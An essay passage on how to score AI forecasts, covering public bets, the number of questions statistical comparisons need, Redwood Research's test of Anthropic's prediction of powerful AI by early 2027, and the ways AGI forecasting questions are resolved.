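Settling the bet may be difficult. A panel of judges has to decide what AI could do at modest cost, say $1m of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried. This is fairer to Brundage, who shouldn't lose because no company wanted to write a prize-worthy screenplay, but it makes the judges estimate the result of an experiment nobody ran. They also have to agree on what "Pulitzer-caliber" means. The mathematics task has a clearer test. After a mathematician raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage suggested giving an AI 20 papers and requiring it to convert the proofs in all 20 into a form that software can check.

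Both men also promised to donate the same amount whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity and some credibility.

Bets are more informative when both sides publish their probabilities, because readers can then work out in advance how much each outcome would favour each forecast, without guessing what either side believes. Remmelt and Marcus (apparently a different Marcus) do this in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. They define a crash by revenue thresholds, such as less than $8.5bn of quarterly data-centre revenue at the chipmaker Nvidia by the end of 2026. Remmelt gives himself roughly a 25% chance of winning, and Marcus gives him about 4%. A crash would favour Remmelt's forecast by 2.6 bits, and no crash would favour Marcus's by 0.4 bits.

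### Older predictions and two readings of them

Most forecasts of AGI can't be tested this way because the date is too far away. In the 95 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala analysed, experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. That is soon enough to interest an audience, but by the time such a forecast fails, few people remember who made it. The experts also contradicted each other considerably, so most of them must be wrong. Some of them may still know something, but expertise alone is a poor way to identify them.

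Many predictions about AI have no date. Armstrong and Sotala's examples include the claims that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were cheap to run and easy to copy, and that people could build an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating it. If nobody ever scans a brain, the second prediction hasn't failed, so it would be unfair to grade it as though it had a deadline. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) proposed sorting such claims by type before judging them, and tried this on five famous cases, including Kurzweil's book.

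Two writers reached opposite conclusions about futurists in general in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had commissioned scores for predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov did well and Heinlein badly, and Karnofsky called his post *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine*. The engineer Dan Luu scored a different group, including Kurzweil, and thought most did very badly.

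Karnofsky and Luu differed partly because they had different purposes. Karnofsky wanted to know whether long-range forecasting is hopeless, and a moderate share of correct predictions is enough to suggest it isn't. Luu wanted to know which methods work, so it mattered a great deal whether the correct predictions were difficult. He gives the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, but explains that Caplan mostly makes very conservative predictions and bets against other people's bad ones. Much of Marcus's success in 2025 has the same explanation. Someone who was always right about surprising events would get the same score as Caplan.

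Luu's reading seems the safer guide for deciding whom to trust. Karnofsky's conclusion may still be true, but futurists could be "fine" on average even if some are good and others useless, as seems to be the case with the three writers he considered.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose that two public forecasters did state probabilities, and that both answered the same questions. A judge subtracts one Brier score from the other on each question and checks whether the average difference is clearly different from zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the judge needs about

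n = (2.8 × s ÷ d)²

independent questions. Here d is the true average difference and s is the standard deviation of the differences from one question to the next. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of success.

If the average difference d is 0.02 and the standard deviation s is 0.2, n is 784 questions. A difference of 0.02 is not trivial, since it is the gap between the superforecasters and GPT-4.5 in the 2025 ForecastBench results. Two people who disagreed by 20 percentage points about events with even odds would produce a standard deviation of 0.2. Marcus published 25 predictions for 2025, and at that rate he and a rival would need 31 years to reach 784. If the average difference were 0.05, they would need 125 questions, or five years.

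More questions are needed when some of them are related. Metaculus gives each question in a group of N logically related questions a weight of log₂ (N + 1) ÷ (N + 1), so three related questions together count as 1.5 independent ones. If all the questions came in groups of three, the 784 needed would become about 1,570. In the Metaculus comparison of bots with professional forecasters, the most active bots had a weighted total of 47 questions. That was enough to show that eight bots were worse than the professionals, but the two bots that were ahead of the professionals could easily have been lucky.

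It takes far fewer questions to compare forecasters who disagree strongly. If one says 80% and the other 20% every time, and 80% is exactly right, the average difference between their scores is 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.48, so fourteen independent questions are enough. Public figures who disagree sharply could therefore learn more from a dozen well-chosen questions than from hundreds on which they nearly agree. Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding even one before they settled on the Mathematical Olympiad, which suggests that such questions are hard to find.

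### When reputation is still useful

No forecasting tournament in 2021 included a question about whether companies would build elaborate systems out of many calls to a language model, because hardly anyone had thought of it. Kokotajlo had thought of it, and readers who took him seriously had several years to prepare. Scored forecasters answer questions that other people have written, so a high score is weak evidence that they would have noticed what to ask.

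Luu found the same strength in Bill Gates and other early leaders of Microsoft. Their dates were too vague for him to score, so a reader who accepted only scored probabilities would have ignored their forecasts. But Luu thought their general picture of the future, and of which technologies would matter, was uncannily accurate. He attributed this to deep knowledge and to long discussions with other people who had it.

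A public forecast also puts the forecaster's reputation at risk, unlike an anonymous one. Marcus and Brundage will each face readers who remember the bet, which is a reason to think they believe what they say. But Brundage can be sincere about his 91% and still be badly wrong. Someone whose income depends on public attention may even gain from a bold claim that fails, as long as the next one attracts as much interest.

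It makes sense to let people with a good reputation suggest which possibilities to take seriously, but to ask for their forecasting scores before adopting their probabilities. Somebody can also turn the distinctive claims in an essay like Kokotajlo's into forecasting questions, ask superforecasters for probabilities before the results are in, and later check whether he was more accurate than they were.

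### What a fair public record needs

The roboticist Rodney Brooks comes closer than most public figures to keeping a fair record. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every January until 2050. Because he fixed the list and the review schedule at the start, he can't quietly drop the failures. But he grades his own predictions, as Kurzweil and Marcus do.

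A fair record also needs probabilities, written settlement criteria and an independent grader who, ideally, doesn't know who made the prediction. When the criteria are loose, two gradings can differ widely, as Kurzweil's and the volunteers' did. People who discuss a forecaster's work on a forum the forecaster also uses may grade it too kindly or too harshly. Hiding the name won't always work, because graders will recognise famous claims, but having several graders work separately can at least show how much they disagree.

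Marcus's prediction that valuations could start to fall in 2025 would be easy to make testable. He could have written, "There is a 40% chance that OpenAI's last share sale of 2025 will value it below its last valuation of 2024. If there is no sale, this question is void." He could also have written similar questions for two or three other companies and treated them as one group, since their valuations tend to move together.

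The record should also include a baseline for every question, set on the same day as the forecast. For Marcus's list, this would mostly be the no-change forecast. For Kurzweil's claims about computing, it would be the trend in price and performance, and for Musk's AGI date, it could be the median forecast on Metaculus. The grader should then publish every result, including the questions nobody could decide. Armstrong's volunteers put more than a tenth of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 in that category, while Kurzweil put none there.

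## Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It gave no probability and no criteria for judging whether the prediction had come true. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published that autumn by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes such criteria and gives the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

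### What Anthropic wrote

The term "powerful AI" comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in October 2024. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*, he thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take "much longer".

In its recommendations for the government's AI plan, Anthropic (2025) listed four abilities of powerful AI. It would match or beat Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. It could use every interface available to a person doing digital work, such as video, a mouse or a web browser. It could reason through complex tasks by itself for "hours, days, or even weeks", asking for clarification when needed. And it could control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections. Amodei's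 essay also described millions of copies running at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

The prediction is less clear about the date than about the abilities. Anthropic used stronger wording in the accompanying announcement than in the recommendations themselves, and Amodei (2026) discussed the date again the following January in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

| When | Where | Wording | When it could turn out false |
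|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei's essay | As early as 2026, or much longer | Never |
| March 2025 | Announcement | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Mid-2027 |
| March 2025 | Recommendations | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Never |
| March 2025 | Recommendations | "will be built during this Administration" | January 2029 |
| January 2026 | Amodei's second essay | "as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further out | Never |

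Only the prediction in the announcement can be proven wrong in 2027. A critic can therefore quote the announcement, while a defender can quote the recommendations from the same month. Anthropic attributed the announcement's prediction to Amodei's essay, but Redwood Research points out that the essay was much more cautious.

Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still expected something like this. Redwood's author knew of nobody else at Anthropic with timelines as short as Clark's and Amodei's. At least one employee has since given a timeline nearly as short. People Matters' *Anthropic researcher warns superhuman AI could make humans permanently unemployable by 2027* quotes Tao Lin, who works on safeguards for Claude, as expecting broadly superhuman AI around the end of 2027. Lin said this was his own forecast, not the company's.

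### A reading that can fail

To test a vague prediction, it helps to write down the weakest reading that still deserves the words. If even that reading fails, nobody can complain that the test was too hard. Redwood's author worked mostly from Amodei's description and concluded that powerful AI should be able to do all of the following:

- carry out AI research and development with almost no human help, at least about as fast as people could
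- do nearly all the scientific research that people can do remotely, at any one company or laboratory in most relevant fields
- do the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely.

The author would call the prediction clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these at the start of July 2027. This test is generous, because "early 2027" would normally end in the spring and the test leaves out the laboratory equipment and robots on Anthropic's list. It also doesn't require Anthropic to release the system, although the author expects strong public evidence to appear soon after the system exists.

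The test doesn't cover partial success, however. Suppose that in July 2027 AI can run AI research by itself but can't replace a biologist who works at a computer. The prediction wouldn't be true as Anthropic worded it, but it wouldn't be clearly false either. Asking three separate questions, each with its own probability, would avoid this.

Redwood's author also had to guess how confident Anthropic was. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, while "could" might mean 25%, and the author assumed about 50%. If Anthropic meant 50% and powerful AI doesn't arrive, the 6% forecast scores 0.91 bits better than Anthropic's, which moves even odds between the two to about 65 to 35. If Anthropic meant 25%, the difference is only 0.33 bits, or 56 to 44, so the vaguer wording would reduce the company's penalty by almost two-thirds.

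### Working back from March 2027

The next step is to ask what should be visible six or twelve months before the deadline. If a later event requires an earlier one, anyone who gives the later event a 50% chance must give the earlier one at least 50%. A forecast for 2027 therefore implies forecasts for 2026, even if the forecaster never stated them.

Redwood's author found no such forecasts from Anthropic for early 2026, apart from one about computer code, and derived some from the scenario *AI 2027*. In October 2025 the author judged that the world was about where the scenario had put it in June 2025. In the scenario, AI takes another 27 months, until September 2027, to reach roughly Anthropic's standard. For powerful AI to arrive in March 2027, only 17 months after October 2025, events would have to move about 1.6 times as fast as in the scenario. The author then adjusted the milestones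 by judgment.

| Date | Research engineers' speed with AI | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day; people write very little code by hand |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Usually completes tasks of many months; does a junior research engineer's job with some management |
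| December 2026 | Not stated | Does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Not stated | Does virtually all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Not stated | Powerful AI |

The tasks are drawn at random from an AI company's internal engineering work, and the comparison is with a skilled engineer who doesn't already know the task's details.

Anthropic never endorsed this timeline. Its author assumed that the company expected fairly smooth progress, but a sudden breakthrough could carry AI past several milestones at once. A missed milestone is therefore evidence against Anthropic's prediction only to the extent that such a breakthrough seems unlikely.

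Anthropic's recommendations included one checkable forecast about inputs, which was that training a single leading model would take about five gigawatts of power by 2027. Outsiders can check this more easily than they can check what AI does inside a company, but a power station shows only how much a company is spending, and the model trained with it might still be less capable than expected.

### Why Redwood's author said 6%

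The author doubted the prediction mainly because the usual trends were much too slow. Extending METR's time-horizon trend to the end of 2026 gave 16 hours at a 50% success rate and 3 hours at 80%. METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, so the author guessed that a model's horizon on an AI company's own engineering tasks would be about half as long. The model would then succeed only half the time on a day's work, which is far short of replacing every research engineer.

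Fully automating engineering could also take longer than the trend suggests, because AI often takes more than a year to go from beating decent professionals to beating the best, and because the last few skills may be particularly hard to train. Partial automation would help AI companies automate the rest, but making engineers ten times as fast might speed up overall AI progress by only about 70%. Once engineering is fully automated, powerful AI might still be one to four years away. It would follow quickly only if automated engineering soon led to fully automated AI research, and that research soon produced AI that could do almost anything else.

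Powerful AI could still arrive by early 2027 if time horizons started to grow faster than exponentially, but the author noted that this change would have to happen almost fully within the next two doublings. A breakthrough could also break the trend, but such breakthroughs seem to happen roughly once a decade in software engineering. The author had more sympathy for people who distrusted the trendline, because AI could barely do software engineering on its own eighteen months earlier and people had used time horizons to make predictions for less than a year. Partly for this reason, the author gave a 15% chance that AI would make engineering at AI companies more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026.

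That caution about the trend was justified. METR's estimate for the Mythos preview reached 3.1 hours at 80% in May 2026, more than seven months earlier than the trend implied. The author probably underestimated revenue too, expecting AI companies' annualised revenue to be around $100bn in May 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue alone at $16.8bn for the third quarter of 2026, or $67bn a year. Progress could still be too slow to meet Anthropic's date, even if it is faster than the sceptic expected.

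### The milestones against the evidence

AI seems to have met, or nearly met, the coding part of the March milestone. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. AI may have reached that level a couple of months late, and the remaining share could be more than "very little".

Nobody outside the companies can judge how much faster their engineers work. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April, estimated on average that AI had made their coding four times as fast, which would be well ahead of the June milestone. But coding is only part of an engineer's job, and people judge their own speed badly. Sarma and colleagues describe METR's trial of open-source programmers, in which participants believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. That trial used much older tools, so it is weak evidence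 of the size of the speed-up in 2026, but it is a good reason not to rely on the staff's own estimates.

The length of tasks AI can complete is easier to judge, and AI seems to be behind on that measure. Redwood's March milestone required AI to complete more than half of all day-long tasks at a company. In the autumn, iXBT reported OpenAI figures showing that the company's agents completed only 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These tasks may be harder than typical engineering, and Anthropic's agents may be better. Still, if the figures are roughly right, OpenAI missed the March milestone by more than six months and was far from meeting the September milestone, which involved tasks of many months.

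METR's chart can't show whether AI has reached the later milestones. Redwood converts a two-week task inside a company (80 working hours) to a METR time horizon of 160 hours, but METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

The comparison with *AI 2027* gives a rough check that doesn't depend on one kind of task. If the scenario were compressed evenly, the world would have had to reach the scenario's October 2026 by mid-August. In its grading that month, AI Futures Project put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which places the world between the scenario's late March and late June, about four to seven months short.

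Anthropic published its most direct evidence in September, when it said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The rise is very fast, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and outsiders can't check which tasks they counted. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research or can complete several-week software projects by itself. Anthropic's 26% is well below the 50% threshold, and leading a task under supervision may be less than substantially automating it.

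Also in September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the speed of its research. This is weaker evidence against the timeline than it looks, because if engineers who work ten times as fast raise overall progress by only 70%, engineers who work five times as fast, as in the September milestone, wouldn't double it either. The finding matters more for the following months, when AI is supposed to speed up research enough for powerful AI to arrive by March.

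Claude's share of the work can easily rise without progress doubling in speed. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI companies may need more automation just to keep up their present pace. The best evidence of a speedup is METR's October assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. That figure measures how quickly the models' benchmark scores rise, which also depends on how much computing power the company buys.

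When Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public in late October, it still described automated AI research as a future development. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports its warning that near-future models could substantially automate AI development. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that AI can't yet improve itself in this way. Lawyers write the risk sections of these filings in cautious, conditional language whatever the company believes, so the wording is weak evidence. But the timeline has AI doing virtually all research engineering by December, and a company that close to reaching that point would have had more to disclose.

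AI met the milestone for code and missed those for task length at the only company with published figures. The milestone for engineers' speed can't be graded. Redwood Research had set out in advance how people should update their beliefs after different outcomes. If AI had met the June milestones, the author would have raised the 6% estimate to only about 15%. If progress was faster than the author expected but slower than the timeline, the author would move towards earlier dates, and Anthropic should probably move towards later ones. The evidence from 2026 best fits this second case.

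### Whose code counts as 90%

Amodei made a shorter-term prediction in March 2025. He thought AI would be writing 90% of "the code" in three to six months, and that after a year it "may" be writing nearly all of it. Redwood Research judged that the 90% claim hadn't come true when the six months ended in September 2025, though it called the situation somewhat complicated.

The main complication is that he didn't say whose code he meant. If AI companies write 1% of the world's code, and AI writes 90% of their code and 30% of everyone else's, then AI writes about 31% of the total. "The code" most naturally means everyone's code, and on that reading the prediction almost certainly failed.

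The answer is less obvious for Anthropic alone, because programmers also write a lot of code they throw away. Suppose that in one week a team adds 100 lines to its product, of which AI wrote 60, and runs 400 lines of single-use scripts, of which AI wrote 390. AI wrote 60% of the code the team kept and 90% of all the code it used. By the stricter measure, which counts only code that is kept, Anthropic's share was "over 80%" in May 2026, eight months after the deadline, so even then it might not have reached 90%.

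The second part of the prediction can't fail, because he wrote "may".

A high share of AI-written code would also be poor evidence that powerful AI was near. Around the September deadline, when AI probably already wrote most of the code that Anthropic kept, the company's employees estimated that Claude made them only 20% to 40% more productive. An engineer who spends a third of her time writing code can work at most 1.5 times as fast if AI writes all her code, since the rest of her job takes as long as before.

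### When a developer delays its own prediction

Unlike a weather forecaster, an AI company can affect the outcome it predicts, because it can postpone powerful AI. In June 2026 Amodei called for binding regulation of AI like that for cars, aeroplanes and drugs. On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in favour of slowing the advance of AI models. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040 Was Reportedly Once The Plan* quotes his view that the delay is worthwhile "so long as we use the time we gain well".

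Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by July 2027, Anthropic's defenders can point to these pauses as an explanation.

Whether a pause excuses a miss depends on what kind of forecast the company made. A forecast without conditions already includes the chance of a pause. Suppose Anthropic had believed in a 50% chance of powerful AI by mid-2027 if nobody slowed down, a 10% chance if the industry did, and a 30% chance of a slowdown. Its forecast should then have been

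0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%

If the company had published the 38% forecast, a judge should score it whatever happened, but a slowdown would void the 50% forecast if the company had published only that one, with its condition. Anthropic wrote "we expect", and the only condition in its recommendations was a vague reference to "current research trajectories", so by this standard the pauses would not excuse a miss.

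A more lenient judge could instead extend the deadline by the length of the delay. Stopping all work for a month delays the result by about a month, so a July deadline would move to August. The pauses in August 2026 were shorter than that or covered only part of the work, so they can't explain a miss of a year. Anthropic's prediction was also about AI systems in general, so a pause at one company matters only if that company would otherwise have built powerful AI first.

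A lasting slowdown would be a much better excuse for a missed prediction. If every leading company had halved its pace from mid-September 2026, the work planned for the nine and a half months before July 2027 would have taken nineteen, making April 2028 the fair deadline. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's share filing makes clear that the company will not slow down alone. It has accepted outside evaluators working inside the company, and says any other measures have to apply to the whole industry.

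A respectable argument for leniency is that nobody should want a developer to hurry to save its reputation as a forecaster. Publishing a probability for each case beforehand would remove that pressure and be more useful to governments. Sarma and colleagues argue that officials who are told only that an event has a 20% chance learn little about whether anything they do would change it. They recommend asking how timelines differ under particular investment or diplomatic choices.

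### Forecasts that become targets

A forecast can also hasten the event it predicts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about progress in computer chips. The American semiconductor industry then used it as the baseline for its planning, and companies expected to lose to competitors if they fell behind it. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A chipmaker who predicted in 1995 that the curve would continue was partly describing what the industry had agreed to attempt.

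Anthropic's prediction was also both a forecast and a reason to act. The company gave it to the government alongside a request for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027. If officials had believed the forecast and built the power stations, they would have made it more likely to come true. By October 2026 the company had a stronger incentive to make it come true. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the share filing, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. Moore described a similar pressure among chipmakers.

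If powerful AI arrives by early 2027, part of the credit, though perhaps a small part, should go to the effort to build it rather than to foresight. Chipmakers had decades of experience shrinking transistors when they adopted Moore's curve as a plan, but nobody has built powerful AI, and a company can't make it possible by a certain date just by trying hard.

Amodei's calls to slow down could delay powerful AI. If early 2027 passes without it, a slowdown will be a testable explanation only if he has said before July which companies slowed down, by how much, and what date he would have predicted without the slowdown.

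## Forecasts of when AGI arrives

Anthropic described "powerful AI" in enough detail for Redwood Research to write a test for it, but people who forecast AGI don't agree on what it is. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs a series of reasoning tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. An autonomous AI that outperformed humans at most paid work after enormous amounts of training, but learned new games more slowly than a child, would meet OpenAI's definition but not the foundation's.

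The definition of AGI can affect a forecast more than moving the deadline by decades. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters in the 2022 risk tournament gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. A survey after the tournament defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that changes the world as much as that would, and superforecasters gave it only a 13% chance by 2070. The experts' figures were 45.5% by 2050 and 25% by 2070. Many more people answered the survey than the Bostrom question, and the survey offered no reward for accuracy, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But it would be odd for the later date to get the lower probability if people had the same event in mind when answering both questions.

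The AI researchers forecast that machines would beat people at every task by 2047 but would not fully automate labour until 2116. They may also have had different events in mind. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that they may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought carefully about the questions.

Anyone who writes a forecasting question about AGI has to decide how to settle it if people still disagree about what "AGI" means when it comes due. They can list conditions in advance, name a judge, or poll a panel.

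### A list of conditions

Metaculus has had a question since January 2020 about when the first "weakly general" AI will be announced. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system that can do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a program that judges can't tell from a person in a typed conversation
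- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big"
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
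- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be unified enough to explain its SAT answers or describe what it is doing in the game, so a developer can't simply combine four separate programs. The author chose tasks that a typical college-educated person could easily complete.

The conditions are outdated. The Loebner contest was last held in 2019, and a judge could identify a commercial chatbot by asking for something its developer forbids, so the test would measure company policy more than intelligence. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, yet Astra may be unable to meet the SAT condition, which covers school mathematics. Developers train such models on huge amounts of text from the internet, and outsiders can't check how many old exams it included.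 Few companies have much reason to run a model on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old video game, for 100 hours of play to settle a question on a website.

In a post reported by Blockchain News' *Metacalculus Bet Update*, the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four conditions as met, all but the Atari game. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd sentences and GPT-4 with the SAT, but the question requires a single system to meet every condition. A later model can probably do what these three did, but someone still has to demonstrate it. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test, rather than the Atari game, is the hardest condition, because it is the only one with an opponent trying to make the AI fail.

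Forecasters on this question are predicting when somebody will demonstrate that one system meets all four conditions, or when a developer will credibly say that it does. That could be years after most people think weakly general AI exists. At least one trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* took this into account, explaining that he was betting on no because of the Atari game and the requirement for a unified system.

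The question can also resolve too early. *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would be dangerous or catastrophic to humanity* describes a hypothetical developer who fine-tunes GPT-5 on SAT problems, Winograd sentences and *Montezuma's Revenge*. This single network could explain its answers, but the extra training would probably make it worse at unrelated tasks.

Metaculus has a second, harder question about the "first general AI system". According to copies kept by Longterm Wiki, the AI must pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio while judges try to expose the machine. It must also do well on MMLU and on programming problems, and assemble a scale model of a 1979 Ferrari racing car or something equivalent. An AI that could do every office job but couldn't control a robot's hands would fail. Some people still think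 the conditions are too easy. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the chance at 76% that the question will settle on something the market's author wouldn't call AGI, though there were only a handful of them.

Even carefully written conditions need interpretation. Metaculus's administrators read the Loebner condition as a test by reasonably well-informed judges who try to expose the machine, which made it harder than some forecasters may have assumed. Clarifications like this are often unavoidable, but they change what earlier forecasts were about and can cost bettors money. Mint's *How a student’s surefire bet on Polymarket went to zero* describes a student who lost $35,000 when the betting site Polymarket clarified that news of a sale also had to come out before the deadline.

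Some forecasting questions are annulled because they can't be settled. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) estimate that this happens to about 8% of Metaculus questions. Questions about AGI may be more likely than most to be annulled, because they have to stay meaningful for decades. The Metaculus question on weakly general AI doesn't close until 2200.

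Even a fixed list of conditions can leave the decision to a small panel. Under the early version, if people dispute whether a system meets the conditions, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote.

### Nick Bostrom as judge

The 2022 tournament avoided a list of tests in one of its questions by asking whether Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
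|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Experts on AI | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The Forecasting Research Institute contrasts the superforecasters' 1% with the domain experts' 9%, but the 9% is the median forecast of only five people, so one or two different answers could have changed it a lot. When experts in other fields are included, the figure for 2030 is 3%, much closer to the superforecasters'.

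A judge like Bostrom can ignore an AI that has merely been trained for the test, and can recognise one that is plainly general but has never played *Montezuma's Revenge*. But the forecaster then has to predict Bostrom as well as AI:

chance he affirms AGI = chance that AI meets his standard × chance that he says so if it does

A forecast of 9% could come from someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of meeting the standard and that he would almost certainly say so if it did. It could also come from someone who thinks AI has a 30% chance and that he would say so only 30% of the time. The two forecasters disagree a great deal about AI, but they get the same score.

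His standard may also change, since people who have used AI for years often expect more of it. He could decline to give a clear answer, or other people's opinions could sway him. He was born in 1973 and would be 127 in 2100, so the superforecasters' 74.8% for that year makes little sense as a forecast about him unless somebody else can answer in his place. Most of them probably ignored the judge and forecast AGI itself.

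The same tournament also asked when "advanced AI" would arrive, using fixed conditions that included a two-hour Turing test and, again, *Montezuma's Revenge*. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. These dates fit their answers about Bostrom fairly well. The experts gave a 45.5% chance that he would affirm AGI by 2050, and the superforecasters gave 20.5%. In 2022 both events seemed far away, so it made little difference whether fixed conditions or Bostrom's judgment settled the question. The choice matters more as AI approaches the level at which people disagree about whether it is AGI.

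### A panel that votes later

In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel will agree that AGI exists, and for the year in which that would happen. It gave the panel a demanding definition of AGI. A commercially available AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces.

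The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority will agree before 2100 that AGI has arrived. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

Headlines that give 2050 as the experts' date for AGI omit the condition attached to that forecast. Multiplying each of the later probabilities by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of agreement by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance doesn't pass 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

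A panel vote depends less on one person's unusual views, but the forecaster has to predict what a majority will believe. If 45 of 100 members think AGI exists, replacing ten who disagree with ten who agree raises the share to 55% without any change in AI. Over 25 years, most of the panel would have to be replaced. The panel may not last that long, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey.

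The members may also remember different definitions. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's post requires the AI to beat top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a higher bar than the 90th percentile in the main text.

People can easily misread forecasts of a vote. The institute corrected its first report on the panel after critics found an error involving a question that the panel's later views would settle. If a panellist expects 30% of her colleagues to say in 2030 that progress has been rapid, that doesn't mean she gives rapid progress a 30% chance. She might be sure that progress will be moderate and that 30% of her colleagues will misjudge it.

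### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him more cautiously, as thinking that people looking back in a couple of years would date AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this model.

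Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Forrester agreed that Huang's claim sounded like marketing, but also criticised Marcus, who had helped to develop a definition of AGI, for arguing instead from the ten tasks in his bet. Several of those tasks seem closer to superintelligence.

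The best-known evidence for Brockman's claim was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. Astra scored 99.9% with software that lets it keep its hidden reasoning from one step to the next, and in a similar run it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It scored 62.7% with the standard software from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in this standard setup, which Astra can't yet do. The foundation had also said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that beating it would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. The AI researcher Toby Walsh says in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* (2026) that the word "general" probably means there will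 never be a single test for AGI.

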